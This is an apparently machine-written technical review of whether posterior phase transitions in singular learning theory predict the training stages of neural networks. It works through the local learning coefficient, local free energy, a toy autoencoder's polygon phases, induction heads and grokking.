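# Testing whether Bayesian posterior sequences in sample size predict the training stages of large networks

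## Two sequences: the posterior as data grows and the network as it trains

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its data. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, studies Bayesian learning instead, in which every possible setting of the weights has a probability that changes with new data. As the amount of data grows, most of the probability can move from one kind of solution to another within a short range of sample sizes. Researchers also see networks reorganise suddenly during training, between quieter periods. According to a conjecture from 2023, these two sequences of changes correspond. If that is right, the mathematics of Bayesian learning could help predict the order in which a large network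 acquires its abilities. So far, researchers have compared the two sequences directly only in small systems.

### The posterior as data grows

Write w for the full list of weights and n for the sample size, the number of training examples. If the network outputs probabilities, its loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, and Lₙ(w) is the average of that loss over the n examples. Bayesian learning also needs a prior, φ(w), a probability distribution over the weights that the modeller fixes before seeing any data. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, treats the prior as part of the model's design and not as anybody's belief, because a single weight in a network has no concrete meaning for a person to hold beliefs about. The posterior is the distribution over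 weights once the data are in:

posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n · Lₙ(w))

The sample size is in the exponent, so a fixed difference in loss has a larger effect on the posterior as the sample grows. If two settings of the weights have equal prior density and losses that differ by 0.01, the one with the lower loss has 2.7 times the posterior density of the other at n = 100 and about 22,000 times at n = 1,000. The formula does not include a starting point, step size or training path.

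For the models in a first statistics course, such as a straight line fitted to points, the posterior changes simply as n grows. These models are "regular", meaning that different parameters give different predictions and any small change in a parameter changes the predictions to first order. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior of a regular model settles into a bell curve around one best parameter, with a variance proportional to 1/n, so four times the data halves the curve's width. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses this theorem as its contrast case.

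Neural networks break both conditions. A common type of unit, the ReLU, passes on its input if positive and outputs zero otherwise. Doubling the weights that lead into such a unit and halving the weights that lead out leaves the function the network computes exactly the same. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, called symmetries of this sort boring in the 2024 AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, since they hold everywhere in the space of weights. The interesting freedom to change the weights differs across that space. One solution may use all its weights, while a cruder one leaves many of them free to vary without increasing the loss. Statisticians call a model with such freedom singular.

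A phase is a region of the space of weights that one kind of solution dominates. The posterior mass of a phase depends on how low the loss gets there and on how much room there is at nearly that loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that phase A has a loss 0.01 higher than phase B but a thousand times as much room. At n = 100 phase A holds more than 99% of the mass of the pair. At n = 500 it still holds 87%. At n = 900 it holds 11%, and by n = 1,500 almost nothing. The two are equal near n = 690, their critical sample size, and the swap is a Bayesian phase transition. (In a real model the ratio of the two volumes also changes with n, but only as a power of n, while the advantage in loss acts exponentially. The free energy formula in the next section puts the two effects together.)

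Watanabe writes that in a singular model the favoured set of parameters "jumps from a neighborhood to another one as sample size increases". A regular model has no such jumps because it has only one best parameter. He adds that even a huge dataset is far from infinite when the model is a deep network, which is why the jumps matter at the sample sizes people actually use. His formulas are asymptotic, though, and the lower-order terms they leave out could hide or move a transition at any particular n.

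### How much room a solution has

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, makes "room" precise. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by counting nearby weights. Start at a local minimum of the loss, allow the loss to rise by at most a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the surrounding weights that stay within the tolerance. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and in the simplest case

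V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

for some constant c. (In other cases a power of log(1/ε) multiplies the right-hand side.) The exponent λ is the LLC. Two one-dimensional examples show what it measures:

- If the loss rises as w², the allowed interval is |w| ≤ ε^(1/2), so a quadratic direction contributes 1/2.
- If the loss rises as w⁴, the allowed interval is |w| ≤ ε^(1/4), so a quartic direction contributes 1/4.

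Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the interval by a factor of 100 for w² and by a factor of 10 for w⁴. A direction in which the loss does not change contributes nothing to λ. When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, λ is the sum of the terms' coefficients, and when it is a product of such terms, λ is the smallest of them. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) lists both rules. A sum of squares of ten weights therefore has λ = 5, or λ = 4 if the loss depends on only eight of them. The product w₁²·w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4, which is lower than the value for a quadratic bowl in two weights (λ = 1) or a single quadratic direction (λ = 1/2).

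Lau and colleagues show that the LLC, λ, is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small permitted error is halved. A solution with a higher LLC is therefore more complex, in that its weights must be set more exactly. The LLC can differ between the minima of a network, whereas in a regular model with d parameters it is always d/2. Curvature alone would miss some of these differences, because a quartic direction and a perfectly flat one both have zero second derivative at the minimum.

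Nobody can work out λ by hand for a practical network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by disturbing the weights. They start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and explore its surroundings with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. Each SGLD step does three things to the weights: it moves them slightly downhill on the loss of a small batch of data, pulls them back a little towards the checkpoint, and adds random noise. After many steps the visited weights approximate a sample from a posterior confined to the neighbourhood, with the influence of the data turned down by a factor of log n. The estimate is

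λ̂ = (n / log n) · (average loss of the visited weights − loss at the checkpoint)

so a solution that tolerates disturbance gets a low value. The estimator came close to the known answers in deep linear networks (stacks of matrices with no nonlinearity between them) with up to 100 million parameters. For language models no known answers exist to compare with, and in the AXRP interview Murfet put more trust in changes of the estimate than in its absolute size.

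### Stages in a training run

At each step, gradient descent has one setting of the weights rather than a distribution over possible settings. A training run can still be divided into stages, which are periods marked off by plateaus or turning points in a measured quantity such as the loss or the estimated LLC.

The best-known example comes from transformers, the architecture of today's language models. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to that B and raises the probability that B comes next. An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the identity of the one before it, so an ordinary single-layer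 transformer cannot form one.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much a model gains from context by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. Early in training, the gain stayed below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms). It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and stayed there until the end of the run. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. One-layer models had neither the bump nor the heads. When the researchers altered the architecture so that each position could also use information from the previous token, one-layer models showed the same rise in gain, and deeper models showed it earlier.

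On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, the models became better during this window at completing "Dursley", a name that recurs. They became worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" in the text had been followed by "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues call this episode a phase change, though their experiment doesn't involve a posterior. How sharp the change looks depends on what one measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that many heads can become induction-like gradually in controlled settings, and their contributions can add up to a sudden change in the total. The stage boundaries also depend on the measure. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) divide training at plateaus of the estimated LLC, and the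 induction circuit in their small language model forms across two neighbouring stages.

In larger networks, the loss curve may show hardly any stages. In the AXRP interview, Murfet attributes this to large models learning many things at once. While one structure is stuck, the model keeps memorising other things, such as the names of US presidents, so the total loss keeps falling. He expects changes that affect the whole network to be rare, and most others to be confined to some of the weights or some of the data.

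### The conjecture and its origin

Watanabe's account of jumps concerns the posterior. Researchers extended it to training in 2023 with developmental interpretability, a research programme that tries to understand a finished network by studying how its structure formed. Its founders conjectured that most of the "phase transitions" reported over training time are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense. Induction heads were one of their motivating examples.

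Later that year, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) stated the idea in a testable form in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Under their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, if training takes a network from phase α to phase β, the posterior should also shift from α to β at some sample size. The converse need not hold, because the posterior may shift between regions that are far apart or separated by high loss, and gradient descent may never make the same move. Chen and colleagues stress that the two kinds of transition are not necessarily related.

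They expect some relation between the two sequences because the same loss landscape supplies the candidate points for both. The posterior concentrates around points where the loss is low and the surrounding volume is large, and the degenerate points of the loss, called singularities, determine where these points lie. Gradient descent moves over the same loss and slows down near critical points, where the gradient vanishes. This slowdown appears as a plateau in the training record.

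This is a good argument that the same solutions should appear in both sequences, but a much weaker one that they should appear in the same order. The posterior weights all regions relative to one another, however far apart they are, while gradient descent can only follow the slope from its current position. Training also has settings that do not appear in the formula for the posterior. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated LLC was lower. The sequences are also indexed differently, one by training step and the other by sample size n. Murfet compares them because a network is trained on more and more examples, much as the posterior is conditioned on more examples when n grows, but he says plainly that nobody has justified this step rigorously. A run that passes over the same dataset several times can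 go through new stages while n stays fixed.

Some accounts of training transitions do not use a posterior. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weight space, and found that only three of these dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. The time until it emerges grows with the square of the context length. Deriving the timing from the training dynamics alone does not contradict the conjecture, but it means that a sudden transition is not by itself evidence for a Bayesian antecedent.

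Researchers describe the link cautiously. Lee and colleagues treat Bayesian learning as an idealised model of the optimiser, derive predictions from it and test them on real networks. Hoogland and colleagues write that the general connection "remains to be understood". *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models but only "conjecturally related" to the training stages of transformers.

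### The obstacle in large networks

A direct check would sample the posterior at a series of values of n, note which phase holds the most mass at each, and compare that sequence with the stages of a training run. The first step is infeasible for a large network. The standard samplers need the gradient over the entire training set at every step, which Lau and colleagues call prohibitive at modern dataset sizes. SGLD avoids this by using small batches, but to measure how much mass each phase holds, a sampler has to travel between phases many times, and in a space of millions or billions of dimensions it may never leave the region where it started. Murfet told AXRP that he did not believe anybody has a method for accurately modelling the posterior of a very large network, or probably ever will.

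Current work therefore samples only locally. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), for instance, treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as a "local Bayesian model" and studies the network through it. The pull towards the checkpoint keeps sampling computationally feasible, but it also keeps the sampler away from every phase that training did not enter. The method can estimate λ for the region where the network already is, but not the share of the whole posterior that this region holds at any n.

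## What the theory predicts, and four strengths of the claim

With the learning coefficient as the measure of room, a single formula can weigh a phase's room against its loss.

Start with the marginal likelihood, the integral of φ(w) · exp(−n · Lₙ(w)) over all weights, and consider the part that comes from phase α. Let L_α be the lowest loss in the phase. The exponential is near its peak, exp(−n · L_α), wherever the loss exceeds L_α by no more than about 1/n. Those weights fill a volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Multiply the two, take the negative logarithm, and the result is the local free energy of the phase:

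F_α(n) ≈ n · L_α + λ_α · log n + c_α

The phase with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior mass. All logarithms in this report are natural, so a phase whose free energy is 1 lower than another's holds e ≈ 2.7 times as much mass.

This argument is only a sketch, but Watanabe proved a theorem behind it. In the version Levine (2026) gives in *Math for AI safety*, the expansion has one more growing term, −(m − 1) · log log n. The multiplicity m is a whole number determined by the logarithms in the volume law. It is 1 for an ordinary bowl and 2 for the loss a²b², whose zero set is a pair of crossing lines. The remainder stays bounded as n grows. Chen and colleagues fold the log log n term, the prior and the bounded remainder into c_α and treat the total as constant. This is a mild simplification, because log log n grows only from 1.9 at n = 600 to 3.0 at n = 1 billion.

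### When two phases swap places

Let ΔL, Δλ and Δc be the values for phase β minus those for phase α. The two phases have equal free energy when

n · ΔL + Δλ · log n + Δc = 0

and the n that solves this equation is their critical sample size. In the invented example of the previous section, where the swap came near n = 690, a difference of about 1.06 in λ would account for the thousandfold ratio of room.

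If the constants are equal, the equation becomes

n / log n = −Δλ / ΔL

Suppose that β has the lower loss, as it would if training had moved from α to β. Then ΔL is negative, and the right-hand side is positive only if λ rises. The reason is simple: a phase with lower loss and also more room wins at every sample size, so there is nothing to swap. (The left-hand side is never below e, and it takes every larger value twice, once at an n below e. That lower crossing is an artefact of applying a large-sample formula to one or two examples.)

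The size of −Δλ/ΔL determines when the swap happens. In an invented example with three phases, λ rises by 3 and the loss falls by 0.01 from A to B, a ratio of 300. From B to C, λ rises by 1 and the loss falls by 0.02, a ratio of 50. The critical sample sizes are about 2,325 and 282, so the second step would come before the first, even though λ rises at both. The posterior would instead go straight from A to C, at about n = 908. The LLC can therefore rise at every stage of training even if the posterior would not pass through those stages in that order.

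The constants can also allow exceptions to the rule that λ must rise. Suppose that the loss falls by 0.01 and λ falls by 1, but c rises by 6 because the new solution has larger weights, which are less probable under the prior. The equation then has a solution near n = 121. Chen and colleagues expect a solution when Δλ and Δc are both positive, show that none exists when both are negative, and find the mixed cases hard to settle in general. So a fall in the LLC rules out a Bayesian transition only if the difference between the constants is too small to offset it. The constants matter most at small n, where the loss term is still small.

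The definition of λ also assumes a local minimum, but Levine points out that the plateaus of a deep linear network lie near saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions. The volume of weights that do almost as well as the saddle, or better, does not shrink to zero with the tolerance, so it has no exponent of the usual kind. One candidate replacement counts only the weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. Levine poses the open problem of finding the right quantity at a saddle and proving or refuting that it increases as the loss falls. The standard LLC estimator still returns a number at a saddle, but the free energy formula does not justify using that number there.

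### The lower hull

With the constants left out, all phases can be compared at once on a graph with λ on the horizontal axis and L on the vertical. Dividing the free energy by log n gives

F / log n = λ + s · L, where s = n / log n

At a fixed n, points with the same value of this expression lie on a straight line with slope −1/s. As the line moves up from the lower left, the first phase it touches has the lowest free energy. At small n, the line is steep and first touches a phase with a low λ. As n grows, the line flattens, and the point where it first touches a phase moves down and to the right.

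The line can only meet the corners of the lower convex hull, the shape of a string pulled tight beneath the points. The phases at these corners therefore dominate the posterior in turn, from left to right. A phase above the hull never dominates, even if its loss and its λ both lie between those of two phases that do.

The rule that Chen and colleagues derive for two successive transitions requires the slope ΔL/Δλ to be less negative for the second than for the first. The invented path from A to B to C breaks this rule, because its slopes are −0.0033 and then −0.02.

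The constants make the hull slightly inexact. A phase that lies above it by δ in loss has nδ more free energy, and only a lower constant can offset that. At n = 1,000, a gap of 0.01 adds 10 units, so a difference of two or three units in c would be too small. A gap of 0.001 adds only one unit, which such a difference might offset.

### Four phases of a toy autoencoder

Chen and colleagues worked out these quantities for a very small autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The input has six features, and exactly one is active at a time, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network compresses these six numbers into two, then expands them back to six. Its parameters are six arrows in a plane, one per feature, and six biases.

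In a k-gon solution, k of the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon and the others have zero length in the standard form. The 6-gon represents all six features. The 5-gon represents five and outputs zero for the sixth. In the 5+ solution, the bias of the missing feature is 1/12, so the network always outputs that feature's average value, which lowers the loss by (1/12)² ≈ 0.0069. The 4+ solution has four arrows of nonzero length and outputs the average value for one of the two missing features.

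The LLC, λ, depends on how many parameter directions are fixed. In the 5-gon, the sixth arrow can move in two dimensions as long as it stays short, and its bias can take any sufficiently negative value, so three directions are free. Both 5+ and the 6-gon fix all three. Fixing each direction adds 1/2 to λ, which therefore rises from 7 to 8.5 in both cases.

When calculating the constants c, Chen and colleagues keep only the contribution of the prior, a standard normal distribution over each weight. Each c is therefore half the sum of the squared weights, up to a term that all phases share. The table gives their values and the resulting free energies at four sample sizes (author's arithmetic). The λ for 4+ is based on an estimate, and the other three are theoretical.

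| Phase | λ | L | c | F at n = 300 | F at n = 500 | F at n = 1,000 | F at n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4+ | 5 | 0.10417 | 2.00347 | 61.8 | 85.2 | 140.7 | 248.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.06874 | at least 3.62417 | 64.2 | 81.5 | 120.7 | 194.3 |
| 5+ | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.62764 | 70.6 | 87.4 | 124.1 | 191.8 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.37767 | 69.3 | 83.3 | 113.3 | 167.4 |

Among these four phases, 4+ is lowest at a sample size of 300, the 5-gon at 500, and the 6-gon from 1,000 on. Chen and colleagues put the crossing from 4+ to 5 at about 380 and the crossing from 5 to 6 at 601. They calculate that the first would come at 327 without the constants, and the same method puts the second at about 445. Leaving out the constants therefore keeps the phases in the same order but makes the second crossing about a quarter earlier.

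Solving the equation for the step from 5 to 5+ shows that 5+ overtakes the 5-gon at n ≈ 1,594 (author's arithmetic). But the 6-gon has the same λ as 5+ and a lower loss, so only the constants favour 5+, and the 6-gon overtakes it at n ≈ 202. The 5-gon has more mass than 5+ below 1,594 and the 6-gon has more above 202, so 5+ never holds the most mass. (The formula puts 5+ slightly ahead of both at n = 1, but it is meaningless there.) At n ≈ 1,594, the 6-gon has about 170 million times the mass of either.

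The 5-gon's constant is only a lower bound, because its free bias can be large and negative, which adds to the squared weights. A higher constant would make the 5-gon cross 5+ and the 6-gon at smaller n. Unless the constant were more than six units higher, 5+ could not dominate at any n above 100.

Chen and colleagues print the likelihood with a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, but their tabulated loss values don't include it. Including it would put the crossing from 5 to 6 at a sample size of about 1,317. Their posterior samples show the crossing between 600 and 700, which fits the loss as tabulated.

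### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The stages of training correspond to the phases of the posterior" can mean at least four things:

- Antecedent claim: each training transition between two phases has a Bayesian phase transition between the same two phases.
- Order claim: training transitions occur in the order of their critical sample sizes.
- Sequence claim: training visits the phases that successively hold the most posterior mass.
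- Timing claim: one increasing function converts training time into an equivalent sample size for every transition.

Only the first has a published name, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It requires only that the two phases swap order, regardless of where they rank among the other phases. Chen and colleagues call this a local transition and reserve "global" for a change in the phase that dominates the whole posterior.

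The claims do not all hold for the toy autoencoder. Under gradient descent, Chen and colleagues saw it go from 4+ to 5 to 5+, but not from 5 to 6. Both observed steps have a Bayesian counterpart, at sample sizes of about 380 and 1,594, so the antecedent claim holds for this path. The order claim also holds, because these sizes are in the same order as the steps. The sequence claim fails, because training ends in 5+, which never dominates the posterior, and misses the phase that dominates from 601 onwards.

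On the graph of λ and L, the path from 4+ to 5 to 5+ becomes less steep, as it should, with slopes of about −0.018 and then −0.005. If the constants are equal, checking this bend is equivalent to checking the order claim, and requires only the phases that training visited. The sequence claim also depends on the phases that training missed. For example, 5+ is off the hull because the 6-gon lies directly below it, which cannot be seen from the path alone. Nobody has a list of the missed phases for a large network, so measurements along a training run can support the order claim but cannot establish the sequence claim.

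The sequence claim implies the order claim. If training goes from one dominant phase to a later one, perhaps skipping some in between, then the first phase has higher posterior probability than the second at some n and lower at some larger n, so the two must swap between those sample sizes. The next swap comes at a larger n still, because the second phase dominates in between. The order claim in turn implies the antecedent claim, since a transition without a critical sample size has no place in the order. Neither implication holds in reverse. The path through 5+ satisfies the order claim but not the sequence claim, and the invented path from A to B to C satisfies the antecedent claim but not the order claim.

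The timing claim also implies the order claim, because an increasing function preserves order. For a single run, it adds almost nothing to the order claim, since one can always draw an increasing curve through a few transitions that happen in the right order. The timing claim adds more when the same function must fit several runs, or when researchers fit the function to some transitions and use it to predict others.

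Training can follow the dominant phases exactly and still fail to meet that stronger demand. Suppose one run passes from 4+ to 5 at step 1,000 and from 5 to 6 at step 2,000, while another run with the same settings makes these transitions at steps 2,000 and 3,000. Step 2,000 would then have to correspond to a sample size of 601 in the first run and 380 in the second.

### Turning training time into a sample size

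The obvious candidate for an equivalent sample size is the number of examples processed so far, which is the step number times the batch size. If training passes over its data once, this equals the number of distinct examples seen. Even then, treating this number as the sample size in the Bayesian theory is a convention that no theorem establishes.

When the data repeat, the two counts separate. Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples, in one set of runs for 4,500 passes, so the network processed 4.5 million examples while the number of distinct ones stayed at 1,000. The posterior for 1,000 examples is one fixed distribution and has no sequence of phases. Nor does the crossing from 5 to 5+ fit, because its critical size of 1,594 is larger than the dataset on which the step occurred. (The tabulated losses are averages over the true distribution, and the loss on a particular 1,000 examples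 differs somewhat.)

One remedy is to use a tempered posterior, which is proportional to φ(w) · exp(−nβ · Lₙ(w)). As β grows from zero, this distribution moves from the prior towards the best-fitting weights, with no new data. Repeated passes over the same data might then correspond to increasing β at fixed n, and nβ would replace sample size.

But a thousand examples at β = 10 are not equivalent to ten thousand examples. More data brings the average loss closer to the true loss, whereas a larger β makes the posterior fit the peculiarities of the same thousand examples more closely. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) draws this distinction between the two theories, since singular learning theory concerns large samples and the true loss, while gradient descent runs on the loss of a fixed sample.

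Reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions, complicates the count further because the network's behaviour generates the data and changes as it learns. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* handles this by reweighting each recorded episode according to how likely the policy being evaluated would be to produce it. This makes n well defined as a number of episodes but does not link it to the number of training steps.

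#### Learning rate and barriers

Changing the learning rate might look like a change of units, with half the rate taking twice the time. For noise-driven transitions, the effect is far less uniform. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, analyse Langevin diffusion, a continuous-time idealisation of stochastic gradient descent with equal noise in every direction. They consider two separate sets of weights that both reach the minimum loss, with a barrier of height h between them. The temperature ε is half the learning rate times the variance of the gradient noise. At low temperature, the mean time to cross from the first set to the second satisfies

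log(mean time) ≈ h/ε + (λ − d/2) · log ε + smaller terms

where λ belongs to the starting set and d is the number of weights. A starting set with more room holds the network longer. If everything else is equal, lowering λ by 1 multiplies the waiting time by 1/ε, which is a hundredfold at ε = 0.01.

The local free energy formula has no term for the barrier height, so two transitions can have the same ΔL, Δλ and Δc, and hence the same critical sample size, while one takes much longer. Halving the learning rate doubles h/ε. That doubling alone makes a crossing that started at h/ε = 5 about 150 times slower and one that started at h/ε = 10 about 22,000 times slower, so no single rescaling of time can account for both.

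It is unclear how far this applies to real training. The theorem assumes a simple saddle at the top of the barrier and a periodic space of weights, and Wang and Zhu say that extending it to stochastic gradient descent would require controlling noise that varies from place to place. In addition, many training transitions may be slow descents from a plateau, with no barrier to cross.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) looks directly for a link between waiting times and free energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53. Of these, 168 first memorised their training examples and only later generalised to the rest. The logarithm of the delay varied with the change in free energy in the predicted direction, but the fit was weak. In 60 runs of a toy autoencoder, the direction of the trend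 depended on the method used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive. These tests compared the free energy before and after each transition but did not measure the barrier in between, which Lakkapragada names as the next thing to estimate.

A different model of the noise creates a further problem for using a single timing function. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, treat late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some places are hard to reach. Within a region where λ is roughly constant, they derive a steady state proportional to exp(−γL/D), where γ is a constant and D measures how easily the weights spread. The ratio γ/D takes the place of n in the Bayesian exp(−nL). But D depends on λ, so the conversion between training and sample size would differ from phase to phase. Their derivation assumes large batches and a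 network that has settled locally. If it is right, one timing function for all transitions could at best be an approximation.

#### The missing prior

The posterior also needs a prior, and ordinary training has no explicit one. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, comes closest. It amounts to adding (κ/2) · ‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and κ sets the strength. A normal prior with standard deviation σ adds ‖w‖²/(2σ²) to n times the loss, where n is the dataset size. The two agree if σ² = 1/(nκ), so a fixed weight decay corresponds to a prior that becomes narrower as the dataset grows. To keep the prior fixed as n grows, κ must be proportional to 1/n.

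This can decide whether a transition exists at all. In the toy autoencoder, the 6-gon's loss is 0.02055 lower than the 5-gon's, but half its sum of squared weights is 2.7535 higher. With κ fixed above about 0.0075, the larger penalty outweighs the lower loss, and the 6-gon would not overtake the 5-gon at any large n (author's arithmetic, which ignores that weight decay also shifts the solutions). *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proves that changing the strength of such a penalty can by itself switch a network between a trivial phase and one that learns features. If an experiment varies n and keeps κ fixed, some of the apparent effect of sample size could come from the changing prior.

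Initialization is a poorer substitute. One can treat the distribution of starting weights as a prior, and its width then matters. Halving the standard deviation in the toy autoencoder moves the 5-to-6 crossing from 601 to about 1,043. But gradient descent uses that distribution only to choose where to begin, and doesn't keep weighting solutions by their prior density as the posterior does.

The starting point can even reverse the order of learning. For a solvable case of a two-layer linear network, Levine gives the equation τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a), where a is the amount the network has learned of a pattern with strength s, and τ is a time constant. If a pattern of strength 1 starts at a = 0.000001 and one of strength 0.8 starts at a = 0.001, the weaker pattern is half learned after 4.2τ and the stronger one after 6.9τ. The posterior would acquire the stronger pattern first if both raised λ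 by the same amount, because learning the stronger pattern lowers the loss by more.

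## Small systems in which the sequences can be compared

The toy autoencoder of Chen and colleagues has only 18 parameters, few enough that researchers can sample the whole posterior at many sample sizes n, train the same network by gradient descent, and classify both sets of results using the same list of polygons. A test on a larger network would need all three steps.

### Sampling the posterior

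For each sample size, Chen and colleagues generated 10 datasets and sampled the posterior for each with the No-U-Turn sampler (NUTS), which uses the gradient to make long moves through the space of weights and sets their length automatically. They ran six chains per dataset from random starting points, discarded the first 500 iterations of each chain and kept every tenth of the next 5,000, which gave 3,000 posterior samples per dataset.

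The researchers assigned each sample to a phase by counting the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains all the arrows, and the number of positive biases. For example, a sample with five corners and no positive biases is a 5-gon. Because this rule can misclassify a sample, they also projected the samples into two dimensions, using a distance that ignores rotation and relabelling, and inspected the clusters by eye.

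The samples changed from mostly 5-gons to mostly 6-gons between n = 600 and n = 700, as the free energy formula predicts. The formula predicts a gradual change, with odds of about 6 to 1 for the 5-gon at n = 500 and for the 6-gon at n = 700 (author's arithmetic). A few samples were 5+, as expected for a phase that never dominates.

The experiment also worked with fewer features. With four features, the 4-gon has zero loss and held the most posterior mass at every n. With five, the posterior moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon and, as the theory had predicted, never favoured 4+, although 4+ has a lower loss than the 4-gon.

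The sampling is less reliable at both ends of the range of n. Below n = 400, the samples spread out and some fell near phases outside the plotted list, so Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into any agreement there. At n = 4,000, most chains started in 5+ and rarely left it, although the formula puts nearly all the posterior mass on the 6-gon. The measured share of 6-gons therefore depended mainly on where the chains started.

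### Training the same network

In the first set of training runs, the network started at a 4-gon with added noise of standard deviation 0.01. It trained for 4,500 passes over 1,000 examples, in batches of 20 with a learning rate of 0.005. Most of the 30 random seeds produced no transition, and Chen and colleagues show the seven that did, along with an example in the main text. The second set had 400 runs of 5,000 passes each, starting from posterior samples at n = 100. In both sets, the plateaus matched polygons in the researchers' catalogue of 18 families for six features.

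In the names of the 4-gons, a plus means the same as in 5+, and each minus marks a corner whose bias is so negative that its output is always zero. So 4++− represents three features, and 4+ represents four.

The table lists the eight observed steps, grouped into four chains. The critical sizes come from the free energy equation, using the estimated λ of each 4-gon and the exact λ of 5 and 5+ (author's arithmetic, except the 380).

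| Chain | Step | Features represented | Rise in λ | Critical n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4++−−− to 4+−− | 1 to 2 | 0.20 | 23 |
| 1 | 4+−− to 4− | 2 to 3 | 0.90 | 94 |
| 2 | 4+−−− to 4−− | 1 to 2 | 0.07 | 14 |
| 3 | 4++−− to 4+− | 2 to 3 | 0.80 | 82 |
| 3 | 4+− to 4 | 3 to 4 | 1.90 | 222 |
| 4 | 4++− to 4+ | 3 to 4 | 0.90 | 95 |
| 4 | 4+ to 5 | 4 to 5 | 2.00 | 380 |
| 4 | 5 to 5+ | 5 to 5 | 1.50 | 1,594 |

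Chen and colleagues suggest that the missing step from 5 to 6 may be possible but very unlikely at any given moment. This would explain why gradient descent and the sampler at n = 4,000 both tended to get stuck in 5+, even though the 6-gon fits better.

### The four claims on these data

No transition was clearly observed in both posterior sampling and training. Sampling confirmed the step from 5 to 6, but that step never occurred in training. Eight other steps did occur in training. Seven of them have critical sizes below 400, where the posterior samples are hard to interpret. The eighth has a critical size of 1,594, which is above the range of roughly 200 to 1,000 that Chen and colleagues set out to study. The Bayesian counterparts of the training steps have therefore only been calculated from the free energy formula, and nobody has seen them in posterior samples.

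On those calculations, the antecedent claim holds for six steps. Chen and colleagues call the other two (the first step of chain 1 and the only step of chain 2) inconclusive. The estimated λ rises by only 0.20 and 0.07 in these steps, while the individual estimates have standard deviations of 0.76 to 1.00, so the true λ might fall. The formula is also least reliable at such small n.

This test was easy to pass, however. In 151 of the 153 possible pairs of the 18 catalogued polygons, the polygon with the lower loss has the higher estimated λ (author's count). Almost any training path through polygons of decreasing loss would therefore have shown λ rising, so results from the autoencoder could hardly have refuted the antecedent claim.

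The claim about order could more easily have failed, but the critical sizes do increase within each chain. The first six steps in the table all lower the loss by the same amount, 0.0486, so in chains 1 and 3 the order is right only because λ rises more at the second step. In chain 4, the table uses λ = 5 for 4+, but a separate estimate gives 5.76, which would put the critical sizes of the first two steps closer together, at about 190 and 240. If the order within each chain were random, all three multi-step chains would come out right one time in 24. That figure overstates the evidence because the chains repeat the same kind of geometric change and are not independent trials.

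The sequence claim fails because training never reached the 6-gon, even after thousands of passes over the same 1,000 examples. The timing claim is still untested because the experiment did not compare transition times across runs.

These results depend on where training starts. Chen and colleagues started near a 4-gon so that runs would soon pass through high-loss plateaus, where transitions are easier to see. Starting from posterior samples at n = 100 has a similar effect. Both choices put the network at the simple end of the Bayesian sequence before training begins, so the runs cannot show that gradient descent would reach that end if it started elsewhere. A larger test should use the same random initialization as ordinary training.

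### Grokking at a fixed sample size

Lakkapragada timed grokking, or delayed generalization, in networks trained to add modulo 53. Each network learned from a random 40% of the 2,809 possible sums, so the sample size stayed fixed while training time varied.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tracked the LLC throughout the delay. They trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units, each of which squares its input, on the same task with 100 random seeds. The network fitted its training examples almost at once, but its accuracy on new sums stayed low for a long time. The estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as that accuracy climbed.

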